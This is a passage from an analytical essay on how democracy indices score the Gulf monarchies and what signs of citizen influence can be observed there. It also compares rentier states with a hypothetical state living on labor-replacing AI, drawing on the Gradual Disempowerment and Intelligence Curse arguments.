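Freedom House has the same difficulty with Saudi Arabia, which already scores zero on 16 questions and cannot lose points on them. Its total was 9 in both 2025 and 2026. Freedom House reports that in the year between, the authorities freed dozens of imprisoned activists and social media users, replaced sponsorship visas for migrant workers, and executed at least 356 people, a record. None of these changes altered the total, which moves only in whole points.

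In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators make a similar complaint about regime types. They call the boundaries between the types arbitrary and point out that countries in the same type may be quite different. They recommend looking at the components and the uncertainty around each estimate, and the project publishes hundreds of indicators that allow this. This is good advice for researchers, but it helps less with the single number or label that newspapers and governments tend to quote.

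### Credit for institutions without power

V-Dem puts Saudi Arabia last in the world for electoral democracy and Qatar second to last. North Korea scores higher, at 0.08, and Afghanistan and Eritrea score 0.07. Few people would conclude that North Koreans have more influence over their government than Qataris do. Suffrage is probably the explanation again, because the formula adds 0.0625 if a country's law gives every adult citizen the vote, even where elections offer no choice or do not take place. That would account for most of the score in all three countries. The liberal democracy index corrects the order, with Qatar at 0.09 and North Korea at 0.01.

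Gulf House makes a comparable error with Bahrain, which has the region's highest score for political organizations, 54 out of 100. Bahrain is the only one of the six monarchies that legally recognizes political societies, and it gets 9 points out of 10 for letting them contest elections on slates. But Gulf House notes that no society ran a slate in 2022, and courts had by then dissolved the largest society, Al-Wefaq.

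Laws are easy to check, which is one reason to count them, but questions about practice need experts. According to the V-Dem Institute's codebook, these experts are typically scholars or professionals, and usually citizens or residents of the country they rate. Five or more normally rate each question, and a statistical model combines their ratings, allowing for disagreement and error. V-Dem strongly advises against using a score based on three or fewer ratings, because one expert's departure can shift it when nothing in the country has changed.

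Some of V-Dem's expert-based scores are also surprising. Its deliberative component measures whether leaders give public reasons for decisions and respect opposition and counterarguments. Kuwait scores 0.60 for 2025, one place below the United States with 0.61, even though it had no parliament in that period. Gulf House reports prison sentences for people who had opposed the parliament's closure, and former deputies were among those on trial. The experts may have been thinking of the diwaniyas and the officials who still explain policy to the press. The score's standard deviation is 0.14, so the true value could be much lower.

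The ratings give little sign that experts who live in the Gulf are afraid to give low scores, even though several of these governments imprison critics. Saudi Arabia would probably not be at the bottom if fear had inflated the scores. V-Dem's researchers have also tested whether experts' personal characteristics or ideology predict their ratings and found no systematic effect, though a worldwide test could miss a problem confined to six small states.

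### Who belongs in the denominator

Our World in Data's *Share of population with suffrage* (2025) describes V-Dem's suffrage measure as the percentage of a country's adult citizens who have the legal right to vote in national elections. Experts consider only legal restrictions, and ignore those based on age, residence, criminal conviction or legal incapacity. Universal suffrage scores 100 percent, and suffrage for all men but no women scores 50 percent. Our World in Data gives the same definition for V-Dem's 2026 data.

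By this definition, a government can take the vote from tens of thousands of people without reducing suffrage, provided it takes their citizenship too. Kuwait had about 1.545 million citizens on the official count, and at least 71,059 people had lost their nationality by April 2026. Leaving children aside for simplicity, suppose that every citizen could vote. The share before the campaign was

1,545,000 / 1,545,000 = 100 percent

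and afterwards it was

1,473,941 / 1,473,941 = 100 percent

The electorate shrank by 4.6 percent and the measure did not change.

V-Dem's suffrage measure could even rise, because naturalized Kuwaitis had to wait at least 20 years before they could vote, and many of the people who lost their nationality were women naturalized through marriage. In the extreme case where the 71,059 people who lost their nationality were the only citizens without the vote, the share of citizens with the vote would have risen from 95.4 percent (1,473,941 / 1,545,000) before the campaign to 100 percent after it. V-Dem would then record wider suffrage because the government had taken citizenship from people who could not vote. The true effect is probably between no change and this rise, and even the full 4.6 percentage points would add less than 0.003 to the electoral score.

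Kuwait's decree of August 2026 should have the opposite effect. It permanently bars naturalized citizens from voting but leaves them citizens, so they stay in the denominator. V-Dem dates such changes from the year a law is enacted, so its suffrage measure should fall for 2026. If the government later made these people stateless by taking their nationality as well, the measure would recover, which is a serious flaw in the index.

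The losses would show up if voters were counted as a share of all residents instead of citizens. Adding the 3.2 million migrant workers to the official number of citizens gives Kuwait about 4.7 million residents. Again ignoring age, the share with a vote would fall from about 33 percent to 31 percent, because most people who lose their nationality still live in the country. V-Dem already counts everyone living in a territory when it rates suffrage in colonies.

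Indices have good reasons to count citizens rather than residents in independent states. Almost every democracy lets only citizens vote in national elections, and a measure based on residents would mark down Luxembourg, where nearly half the population is foreign. Citizenship also has a clear legal definition, whereas counting residents would require researchers to judge whether long-settled stateless people, temporary workers and tourists ought to have a vote. A sensible compromise would keep the present measure and publish alongside it the number of eligible voters and the number of people who lost their nationality that year. For Kuwait, researchers could count the latter from the names in the official gazette.

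Considering only citizens may affect other scores too. V-Dem's egalitarian component measures equality in the protection of rights, access to power and distribution of resources. Kuwait scores 0.59, marginally higher than the United States. That is hard to reconcile with a labor force made up mostly of migrants whose legal residence depends on their employers, unless the experts were thinking mainly of citizens. Some indices do cover the whole population. Freedom House includes questions about "various segments of the population" and about economic exploitation. Gulf House devotes 75 of its 1,000 points to foreign communities, and Kuwait ranks last of the six on that scale.

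### Whether the low scores are simply correct

Defenders of the indices can accept most of these criticisms and still say that the Gulf monarchies score badly because they are not democracies. Citizens cannot vote the ruler out in any of the six, and an index that gave these states respectable marks for free health care, polite audiences with rulers or efficient ministries would not be measuring democracy. BTI argues that rulers use such achievements to present an autocratic model as progress, and that they can reverse whatever they have allowed.

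Events since 2024 support this view. Kuwait's emir closed a parliament whose deputies could force out ministers, and Qatar's elected council approved the end of its own elections. V-Dem's ceiling of 0.44 might have seemed unfair to Kuwait before then, but the low scores correctly reflected how little protection these institutions had against the rulers.

A score can accurately compare a Gulf state with Denmark and still be nearly useless for comparing it with its neighbor. Kuwaiti deputies blocked a value-added tax for years, while Saudi Arabia tripled its own with no elected body to object. Oman's chambers asked for a lower income tax rate and got it. These differences matter to the people who pay, but V-Dem's main index hides them almost completely because the states' scores fall within a range of 0.09. Gulf House's scores for the six states span 218 points and so appear to distinguish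 them better, but some of that spread comes from rating closed or appointed assemblies as if they were elected institutions.

The worldwide indices are therefore more convincing as measures of accountability than of responsiveness. They show that Gulf citizens have almost no formal means of punishing a government, but none of the main formulas includes how often a government changes a policy because it expects citizens to object.

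## Which signs of citizen influence can be observed in the Gulf

Published indices mostly rate institutions, so they provide little information about episodes such as the Saudi allowances of 2017 or the Omani protests of 2011. Researchers could also look at what governments and citizens do. Six indicators seem usable: measures that a government announces and then withdraws after complaints, spending that rises after protests, vetoes by an elected body, the share of adult citizens who may vote for a body with powers, how easily the executive can revoke citizenship, and the share of soldiers and police who are citizens.

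### Telling leverage from generosity

A king may raise salaries because he fears a demonstration, because oil has become expensive or because he wants to be popular. He is being responsive in all three cases, but citizens have leverage over him only if he fears what they might do.

An indicator shows that citizens have leverage only if it would fall if they lost their means of putting pressure on the government, such as votes, strikes or disobedience. If a government would pay the same allowances to people who could not protest, the allowances show its generosity rather than their leverage. Accountability requires more than leverage, because a ruler can give in to a riot without having to explain himself to anyone.

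Nobody can observe what a government would have done if its citizens had been powerless. The next best evidence comes from cases where citizens lost a means of pressure, or where similar complaints carried different threats. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help to county governments in China and varied the wording at random. About a third of the counties responded. Counties responded considerably more often when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials, but claiming to be a loyal Communist Party member made no difference.

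Similar experiments on the Gulf's complaint portals are hard to find, and the regional evidence is less controlled. Oman's government, for example, has tended to change its rules on hiring citizens and admitting migrants around periods of unrest, or when it expected unrest.

### Withdrawn measures and spending after protests

Researchers could measure withdrawals by listing every tax, price rise, cut and appointment that a government announces and counting how many it cancels or softens within a year. Saudi Arabia's restored allowances would count, as would Oman's income tax, which became milder between draft and law. *Kuwait Report* (Alnajjar, 2024), an analysis of an Arab Barometer survey, describes a faster withdrawal in October 2022, when Kuwaiti deputies objected to a new cabinet that kept six ministers from the previous one. The prime minister met the parliamentary blocs and, two days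 before the Assembly's first session, formed a different cabinet without eight of his original choices.

A count of withdrawn measures is misleading without a full list of the measures announced, because reversals attract more attention than measures that quietly take effect. A government may also announce a harsher measure so that it can retreat to the one it wanted. Where citizens have the most influence, the count may be low because the government never announces measures it expects them to reject.

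Spending after protests is easier to observe because it appears in budgets. Researchers could measure how much payments per citizen changed, and compare them with what the same government paid at similar oil prices and what its calmer neighbors paid. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Oman all spent more in 2011, but oil prices also rose that year, so citizens might have received some of the money anyway. Timing is better evidence, since oil prices cannot explain why Bahrain's king announced his grant three days before a planned protest. Spending commitments made when money is short, such as Oman's job promises in 2021, are also stronger evidence than those made during a boom.

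### Vetoes and votes

A veto should count only if an elected body refuses something the government has requested and the government does not get it another way. Among the bodies sitting since 2000, Kuwait's Assembly clearly meets this standard, having refused the debt law and value-added tax. Counting vetoes misses what deputies achieve by threatening to use their powers. In the June 2023 election, opposition candidates won 29 of the 50 elected seats, according to International IDEA. That was three more than they needed to remove a minister, so ministers had reason to give way before any vote.

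Powers that exist only on paper can make citizens seem more influential than they are. Bahrain's elected deputies can withdraw confidence from a minister, but Gulf House found no case in which they had removed one. It also reports that deputies may ask no more than one question a month, and that their debates may not include "criticism, blame or accusation" against the government.

The fourth indicator is the share of adult citizens who may vote for a body with powers, which can reasonably be defined as the ability to stop a law or remove a minister without the ruler's consent. Oman and the UAE both score zero by this standard, even though Oman lets far more people vote. Most adult Kuwaitis qualified until 2024, though soldiers, police and many naturalized citizens could not vote. Bahrain is borderline because its appointed chamber can help outvote the elected one.

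Citizens can also have the legal right to vote but be missing from the voter list. Gulf House reports that local activists estimate that tens of thousands of Bahrainis were removed from the lists before the 2022 election. A measure based only on the law would miss these removals, and it would also miss people who had lost their citizenship, as V-Dem's suffrage measure does.

### Citizenship and the security forces

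*How Citizenship Informs Political Authority* (AlSaleh, 2018) describes citizenship in Kuwait and Bahrain as a system of reward and punishment that the monarchies use to keep their authority. Both have punished citizens by revoking their citizenship, Kuwait at about a hundred times Bahrain's rate. The Kuwaiti revocations counted up to April 2026 come to roughly 2,200 a year per 100,000 citizens, compared with about 20 in Bahrain between 2012 and 2019.

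A low rate of citizenship revocation does not prove that citizenship is safe. If everyone believes the government will revoke citizenship, it may never need to do so, and Oman's 2025 citizenship law could work this way. Researchers should therefore also record whether a court can reverse a revocation.

The sixth indicator, the citizen share of the security forces, matters because soldiers and police can refuse orders. Reliable counts by nationality are hard to find. The evidence consists mostly of recruitment campaigns, such as Bahrain's in Pakistan in 2011, and reports of foreign units, such as the UAE's that year. The share of riot police who come from the communities they may have to face would be a more useful measure than the overall citizen share. Conscription would increase the overall share without changing who serves in the riot police, and an all-citizen army could still exclude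 the sect or tribe most likely to protest.

### Kuwait before and after May 2024

Kuwaitis lost their elected Assembly in May 2024, while the ruling family, the oil income and most public jobs remained. If an indicator measures the leverage citizens had through the Assembly, it should have fallen after that.

When the parliament closed, vetoes and the share of citizens who could vote for a body with powers both fell to zero, as they almost automatically would. The government then passed the debt law that deputies had refused, which is more informative because it shows that their veto had been blocking the law.

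Citizenship also became much less secure. The campaign to revoke it began in March 2024, between the dissolution of one Assembly and the election of the next. Alnajjar reports 231 cases on 3 April, the day before the election, and much larger waves began that October. This sequence suggests that deputies had restrained the government. But Kuwait also had a new emir, who had complained about citizenship before he closed any Assembly, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

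Kuwait's spending on salaries and subsidies shows no sign of having fallen since Kuwaitis lost their deputies, so it is not evidence of leverage through parliament. It could still reflect another kind of leverage, because state employees can still strike or protest in the streets. Showing that the spending is pure generosity would require a case in which citizens lost those means too and spending still did not fall.

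The government's promises to wives who lost their nationality suggest some responsiveness after the suspension, but the women cannot enforce them.

The grid shows the six indicators for each of the main cases. "None found" means the evidence from these cases contains no example, though one may still have occurred.

| Case | Measures withdrawn or softened | Spending after protests | Veto used | Vote for a body with powers | Security of citizenship | Citizens in the security forces |
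|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, before May 2024 | Yes: cabinet of 2022 | Unclear | Yes, repeatedly | Most adults | Weak in law, few revocations before March 2024 | No count found |
| Kuwait, since May 2024 | Partly: promises to wives | No large protest | No Assembly | Nobody | Very weak: over 71,000 revocations since March 2024 | No count found |
| Saudi Arabia, since 2011 | Yes: allowances of 2017 | Yes, 2011 | No | Nobody | No mass campaign found | No count found |
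| Oman, since 2011 | Yes: income tax bill | Yes, 2011 and 2021 | None found | Nobody | Weaker in law since 2025 | No current count found |
| Bahrain, since 2011 | None found | Yes, 2011 | None found | Borderline | Weak: about 1,000 revocations by 2020, 69 more in April 2026 | Many foreign recruits |
| Qatar, since 2021 | Partly: naturalized citizens became eligible for seats in 2024 | None found | None found | Some adults, 2021–2024 | Weak for some families since 1996 | No count found |
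| UAE, since 2011 | None found | No large protest | No | Nobody | Weak for critics: seven revocations in 2011 | Foreign battalion reported in 2011 |

Saudi Arabia and Oman have entries in the first two columns, which cover concessions, even though none of their citizens can vote for a body that has powers. Their governments evidently respond to something other than votes. The speed of the concessions in 2011 suggests fear of disorder, which would satisfy the rule. Oman's softer tax bill is a more doubtful case, because the sultan could have ignored his chambers with few consequences. The concession columns therefore indicate responsiveness but only sometimes leverage. The veto column is the best evidence of accountability, but it has had no positive entry since May 2024.

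### What Gulf citizens tell pollsters

Surveys could show whether citizens think they have influence, which the grid leaves out. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, but in the survey Alnajjar analyzed, conducted shortly before the suspension, 63 percent of Kuwaitis said their government was not responsive to what people wanted. Another 26 percent called it somewhat responsive, and 10 percent called it very responsive.

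Trust in government does not rise with citizens' leverage over it either. Arab Barometer's *Kuwait Report* (2019) found that Kuwaitis' trust in the government fell by 37 percentage points and their trust in parliament by 35 between 2014 and 2019, when the Assembly had all its powers. In Saudi Arabia, where the king appoints the whole national council, 87 percent said they trusted the government in a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, the highest figure in the world according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Ranks 1st Globally in Government Trust & Future Outlook*. People who can watch deputies accuse ministers of corruption may well trust their institutions less than people who never hear such accusations.

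Fear may also affect the answers. The Doha Institute's *Arab Opinion Index 2024-25* asked people face to face whether their state represented all citizens equally. In Qatar 72 percent said it did, in Saudi Arabia 69 percent and in Kuwait 57 percent. But 27 percent of Saudis did not know or declined to answer, compared with 5 percent of Qataris and 1 percent of Kuwaitis. Only 4 percent of Saudis said that the state favored some groups or did not represent all its citizens, while 42 percent of Kuwaitis said so. Many Kuwaitis were thus still willing to criticize the state to a stranger after their parliament had closed.

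Saudis were even more reluctant to discuss the internet. Omar, Beshara and Chibani report in *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region* that 40.4 percent of Saudis did not know or refused to answer when asked whether the government should restrict online content. Asked whether anyone was monitoring their social media activity, 32.1 percent of Saudis and 20 percent of Qataris gave no opinion, compared with an average of 11.2 percent in the 14 Arab countries surveyed. Omar and colleagues mention fear as one possible reason so many Saudis did not give an opinion on content restrictions, but some may not have had one.

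Some evidence counts against a general fear of pollsters. In a talk summarized by Georgetown University in Qatar, Justin Gengler, who ran the 2009 Bahrain survey, said that people in Qatar gave much the same answers to sensitive political questions whether or not the interviewer was Qatari, except on relations with foreigners and easier naturalization. This suggests that the interviewer's nationality matters little for most such questions, but respondents who think the government will see their answers have reason to be careful with any interviewer. Officials can also influence which questions pollsters ask. A pollster writing in The Monkey Cage's *Advancing transparency in Arab survey research* (2017) said that officially supervised polls in these countries mostly cannot ask the most controversial political questions, and that he preferred commercial firms for this reason.

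Even candid answers can be hard to interpret. About 74 percent of Kuwaitis in the 2024 survey favored dissolving the Assembly as a way out of the political crisis, and Alnajjar concludes that the public welcomed what happened in May. But until then, dissolutions had usually led to new elections within about two months. The survey also found that 57 percent thought the solution lay largely in new elections under a new electoral law, and 86 percent agreed that democracy was better than other systems despite its problems. Many who favored dissolution therefore probably did not want to go four years without an Assembly.

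Surveys are more useful for checking whether policy follows opinion. In early 2024, 67 percent of Kuwaitis opposed restoring citizenship to everyone who had lost it and posed no security threat, so the emir's campaign began with considerable public sympathy. Gengler's finding about naturalization is a reason for some caution, since respondents may have told a fellow citizen what they thought a good Kuwaiti should say. A majority of 55 percent opposed barring naturalized citizens from voting, and 44 percent supported it, but the emir imposed the ban in 2026.

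### Budget transparency

Citizens who want to hold a government to account need to know how it spends its oil money. The Open Budget Survey scores governments from 0 to 100 on whether they publish eight key budget documents online, on time and in enough detail. A score of 61 or more suggests the public has enough material for an informed debate. In the 2023 edition, Saudi Arabia scored 26 and Qatar 2, against a global average of 45, according to the International Budget Partnership's *Country Results*. Jordan, a monarchy with much less money to distribute, scored 60.

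Newer scores for the Gulf may not exist. The 2025 Open Budget Survey covers 83 countries, down from 125, according to the Palestinian anti-corruption coalition AMAN. International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2025 in MENA* (2026), an announcement of a regional event on the results, names nine Arab countries, none of them a Gulf monarchy.

Saudi Arabia's record also shows that a ruler can publish more budget information without giving anyone the power to object. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia rises up key international budget transparency index* (2020) reported that the kingdom rose 18 places in the budget transparency ranking that year, but the next year its municipal councils ended their term with no new elections scheduled. Investors and lenders also want budget figures, so a government that plans to borrow has good reason to publish them.

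Kuwait's audit reports come closer to meeting the rule. The State Audit Bureau, which checks public spending, used to report to the National Assembly. In October 2024, five months after the Assembly's suspension, the cabinet told the bureau to send its new annual reports to the government and the finance minister instead. Gulf House found that no new annual report had come out since the suspension, and that earlier ones had disappeared from the bureau's website.

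## How far the Gulf resembles a state that runs on AI

Gulf governments can do without most of their citizens' taxes and labor. Some writers on AI expect the same of other governments if AI and robots become able to do most paid work more cheaply than people. They cite oil states as a warning that such governments would stop caring for their populations. The Gulf monarchies fit only part of that warning, because their citizens can rarely hold a ruler to account but most have schools, health care and cheap electricity.

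### The argument about incentives

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. If AI displaces people, these institutions may stop serving them, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Rentier states are one of their examples. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes the parallel with oil its central argument, in four steps:

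- Governments and companies invest in people who bring them taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power.
- Once AI does the work, companies stop hiring, and governments live mainly on taxes from companies that make or use AI.
- Schools and welfare no longer pay for themselves through a more productive population, so governments cut them.
- People without wages cannot support themselves and have little to bargain with.

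A formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood helps quantify the change in revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce it as the most a government could collect by taxing labor:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to the tax. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, if labor receives 60 percent of income, the maximum revenue from taxing labor is 0.6/1.3, or 46 percent of GDP. If labor's share falls to 10 percent, the maximum is 9.5 percent. It falls to 4.9 percent, about what all taxes together raise in the Gulf now, only when labor's share is down to 5 percent.

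A state that runs on AI might not be a rentier state. If it taxed its own country's AI companies, its income would depend on the domestic economy, which would make it a production state in Luciani's terms. It would still want reliable courts and plenty of electricity, but it would have less reason to care whether people had a place in that economy. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, and their residents would pay foreign providers for AI much as they now pay for imported oil.

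Irwin and colleagues propose that those countries adopt a token tax, which is a percentage surcharge on the units of text by which providers bill for AI. Providers would owe the tax where the customer is located, and only on sales to final consumers. The tax would give a government some reason to want its residents to have money to spend, but not if that money came from the government.

### The claim that Saudis and Omanis are destitute

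Irwin and colleagues also use rentier states as evidence of what AI could do to citizens. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil revenue, and write that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, though poverty did become widespread in Venezuela when its economy collapsed in the 2010s.

Saudi citizens in private jobs, who earn less than those in government, averaged 8,031 riyals (about $2,140) a month in 2020. If that were a family of six's only income, each person would have about $12 a day. An estimated 73.5 percent of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to World Bank figures cited by Drago and Laine. The comparison is rough, because the World Bank adjusts for prices and some Saudis earn much less than the average. About half of Saudi citizens live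 in families that receive a monthly payment called the Citizen's Account, so many have modest incomes, but it is hard to say that the government neglects them.

A country where most families were destitute could hardly have cut child deaths as far as Oman did.

The error matters because Irwin and colleagues cite this poverty as evidence that governments stop looking after people whose work they do not need. Drago and Laine are more careful. They think abject poverty is a common result, but they acknowledge that rentier states occasionally build large safety nets and quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The Gulf record supports the narrower argument that a government may still provide for citizens whose money it does not need, but those citizens have little power to make it continue.

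### Norway and the threat of revolt

Drago and Laine see two ways for a country to escape the resource curse. It can build an economy that depends on human labor, or have institutions good enough to share the resource income. Their example of good institutions is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively democratic ones did not. They also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway.

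Norway cannot show whether democracy survives when a government does not need its taxpayers, because Norway's government still does. By Drago and Laine's own figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of its revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Kuwait comes closer, with over 90 percent of revenue from oil, and its parliament lasted six decades with interruptions before the emir closed it. But Kuwaitis never chose their prime minister, so Kuwait did not start as a full democracy. Neither country shows what would happen if a full democracy came to depend almost entirely on rent, as many Western countries might if AI replaced most labor.

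Drago and Laine also consider the threat of revolt, which Eibl and Hertog credit for much of the welfare spending in oil states. They give three reasons not to rely on it:

- The ruler's incentive to neglect people remains, so the threat has not broken the curse.
- A regime that gives in can return to repression later.
- AI would help a state detect nearly every major threat, and cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless.

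The objection about incentives matters little to an Omani family whose children survive, as long as the clinics stay open. Oman's record on whether concessions last is mixed.

Surveillance and drones are a more serious problem, because they would weaken the main leverage Gulf citizens still have. To end the 2011 uprising, Bahrain's king needed loyal police and soldiers, including foreign recruits, and help from his neighbors. A ruler with automated forces might need none of these people. The Gulf cannot show how generous such a ruler would be, since its rulers have always had to consider whether people would obey.

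### Replies to the comparison

Some critics doubt the resource curse itself. When Drago and Laine published *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine replied with passages from historians and social scientists on how a state's income shapes it. In one example, Peru sold guano (seabird droppings) as fertilizer in the nineteenth century, and the income let it abolish a regressive tax in 1855 and put off modernizing its finances. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it does not answer the objection, because a single country cannot show what usually happens.

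Studies of many countries disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. Andersen and colleagues reexamined the data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that this changed because foreign companies took most of the rent until governments in developing countries captured it in the 1970s.

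If this is right, the political effect of AI income will depend on who receives it. AI companies can move profits to low-tax countries, as other technology companies have done. Where they succeed, the government may have neither workers nor AI companies to tax. It would then be short of money, whereas Kuwait has had plenty for most of the past fifty years.

Another objection is that people would notice they were losing power and respond. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, on LessWrong, that people would have more time to understand and correct a slow loss of influence than a coup. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building more AI. The commenter expected a few shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians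 to end up with power, and found it less plausible that all humans would lose control.

The Gulf supports his prediction about concentrated power, since its rent passes through a few ruling families. It is less encouraging about elections and slow change. Time to respond helps only people who still have some means of pressure. Kuwaitis had decades of warning that the ruling family might close the Assembly, and they repeatedly elected deputies who opposed the government, but they had no quick way to stop the emir when he acted.

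Another reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought that a coup, AI propaganda or AI-enabled lobbying was more likely to end popular control than citizens' economic weakness was. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier once people lose their economic role, but conceded that their series mentions propaganda only in passing. Kuwait's suspension of parliament fits their point about coups fairly well, because the emir did it in a single speech and did not have to worry that taxpayers would stop paying.

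Some writers expect automation to make governments more generous. According to The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, voters worry that high taxes and generous benefits discourage work, and this worry should fade if the economy needs less work. A 2019 Project Syndicate commentary suggests that AI could strengthen the Gulf's social contract, with publicly owned machines producing most necessities and citizens having more leisure.

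Both pieces explain how a government could afford to be generous, but Equatorial Guinea shows that wealth alone does not make a government generous. The article in The Argument partly addresses this by being optimistic only if American democratic institutions survive.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lottery. Experience with the Gulf's advisory councils suggests that how members are chosen matters less than whether an assembly can block anything. Qatar's council had much the same limited influence with elected members as with appointed ones.

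### Five points of comparison

The table compares the Gulf monarchies with a state that depends on labor-replacing AI. The entries for the AI state mostly follow the scenario in The Intelligence Curse, in which machines replace people in the economy, the bureaucracy and the military.

| | Gulf monarchies | State living on labor-replacing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of revenue | Oil and gas sold abroad; returns on foreign investments | Taxes on companies that make or use AI, or profits from state-owned ones |
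| Who produces | Mostly foreign workers | AI and robots |
| Who administers | Mostly citizens on public salaries | AI systems with a few human supervisors |
| Who enforces | Citizens, with foreign recruits in some states | Automated surveillance and weapons, with fewer police and soldiers |
| Who protects the state from outside | Foreign allies, above all the United States | Its own automated forces, or a foreign power that supplies them |

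The Gulf most closely resembles a state that runs on AI in how little its production depends on citizens. In several Gulf states, migrants without political rights do most of the work, so citizens who strike cannot stop the economy, as Bahrain's unions found in 2011. A government that relied on AI would be even less exposed to strikes, because it would not depend on migrants either, who can refuse to work even though they risk deportation.

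The Gulf is less like an AI-run state in its administration, because its rulers still depend on thousands of clerks, judges and police officers, who can work slowly, leak documents or warn a relative. Few Gulf officials seem to have resisted orders openly, but rulers have reason to keep them content, which may partly explain why cuts to public salaries are rare. A state with automated offices would not have this reason.

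Oil also runs out, and that prospect may make rulers more willing to share power. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, from the Center for Global Development, compares countries before and after their oil output peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, their average democracy score was about nine percentage points above its trend. Most of the effect came from countries whose output peaked after 1980, which fits Andersen and colleagues' account.

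Drago and Laine point out that AI will not run out as oil will, so a government living on it would have less reason to prepare for change. But a state can invest its oil income and live on the returns after the oil runs out. Kuwait's net foreign assets are worth more than six times its annual GDP, and their returns could pay for much of the state. A rentier state with a large enough fund may already resemble one whose income does not end.

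Foreign powers have also limited Gulf rulers. In 1990 Kuwait's exiled ruling family needed American soldiers, and the US government wanted some sign of democracy in return. The 2026 war showed how much the Gulf also depends on foreign buyers and open sea routes. A state whose machines produced for its own market and defended its borders would need outsiders less, and its citizens would lose the outside help that Kuwaitis twice had. Few states are likely to be that self-sufficient, though, since only a handful of countries and companies can make advanced AI chips.

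### Gulf governments' own use of AI

The Gulf monarchies are spending oil money to become AI powers. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al Jadaan, said, "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data," according to *The Rise of the Gulf States as Artificial Intelligence Powers* (2026) from INSS, an Israeli research institute. INSS notes that Riyadh, Abu Dhabi and Doha see AI as a long-term alternative to oil and gas income.

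*AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) reports that all six Gulf states have published AI strategies. Saudi Arabia set up a national data and AI authority in 2019 and a state-owned company, HUMAIN, in May 2025. HUMAIN has developed an Arabic language model and plans data centers that will use gigawatts of power. The UAE has had an AI ministry since 2017. In 2024, its technology group G42 and the state investment company Mubadala launched MGX, a $100 billion firm that invests in AI infrastructure. G42 is also building a large data center in Abu Dhabi with Microsoft and OpenAI. Qatar has founded a state-backed AI company, Qai.

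If these companies sold enough computing power abroad, the income would meet Beblawi's conditions for rent quite well, because it would come from foreign customers, require few workers and go largely to the government. But it would be less secure than oil income. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) observes that foreign oil companies came to buy something already in the ground, whereas AI companies present themselves as selling countries a resource to develop. A Gulf state has to pay foreign suppliers for chips before it can earn anything, and those suppliers may keep much of the profit.

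The investments tie the Gulf more closely to its American protectors, which is part of their purpose according to *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026). That protection has limits, as the war showed when Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. According to Phenomenal World (2026), it is uncertain whether the Gulf's alliance with Washington and Silicon Valley will bring growth or acute vulnerability. Alexander (2026) is more optimistic in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*.

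Less is known about AI inside Gulf ministries and police forces. Soliman writes that G42 has brought AI and cloud computing to sectors from health care to government, and that Gulf leaders expect AI to strengthen their defense and intelligence services. Neither statement shows how many officials AI has replaced or whether the police use it against critics, and independent evidence on either question is hard to find.

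Kuwait's citizenship campaign, which uses DNA tests and electronic nationality certificates, gives some idea of what automated administration might do, although it does not depend on AI. A government with such a system needs fewer people's cooperation to cut someone off from services.

### Whose jobs AI would affect

Foreign workers probably have the most to lose from automation at first. The Project Syndicate commentary argues that Gulf governments find machines attractive because citizens are such a small part of the workforce and the desert cannot support many more people. A European government can lose voters' support over automation, but a Gulf government that automated building sites would mainly displace people who cannot vote and whose visas depend on their jobs.

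Citizens who work in ministries are safer, even though AI could soon do much of their paperwork. Many already have little to do. If a program processed every permit in Kuwait, the government could go on paying the clerks, because their salaries are largely a way to distribute oil money.

Young citizens without public jobs are more exposed to automation. If Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat quota for a company were 30 percent, the company would have to employ 30 Saudis in a workforce of 100. If it then replaced 60 workers with machines, it would have to employ only 12 Saudis. Automating foreign workers' jobs could therefore reduce the number of citizens companies must hire, unless the government raised the quota.

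Training may not close this gap. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) reviewed the six national strategies and 47 AI initiatives announced between January 2017 and April 2025. It found an emerging two-track system of elite researchers and quickly trained practitioners, and warned that this could split the labor market. Better AI would threaten the practitioners more, since it could take over the routine work they had trained for.

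### Gulf citizens or Gulf migrants

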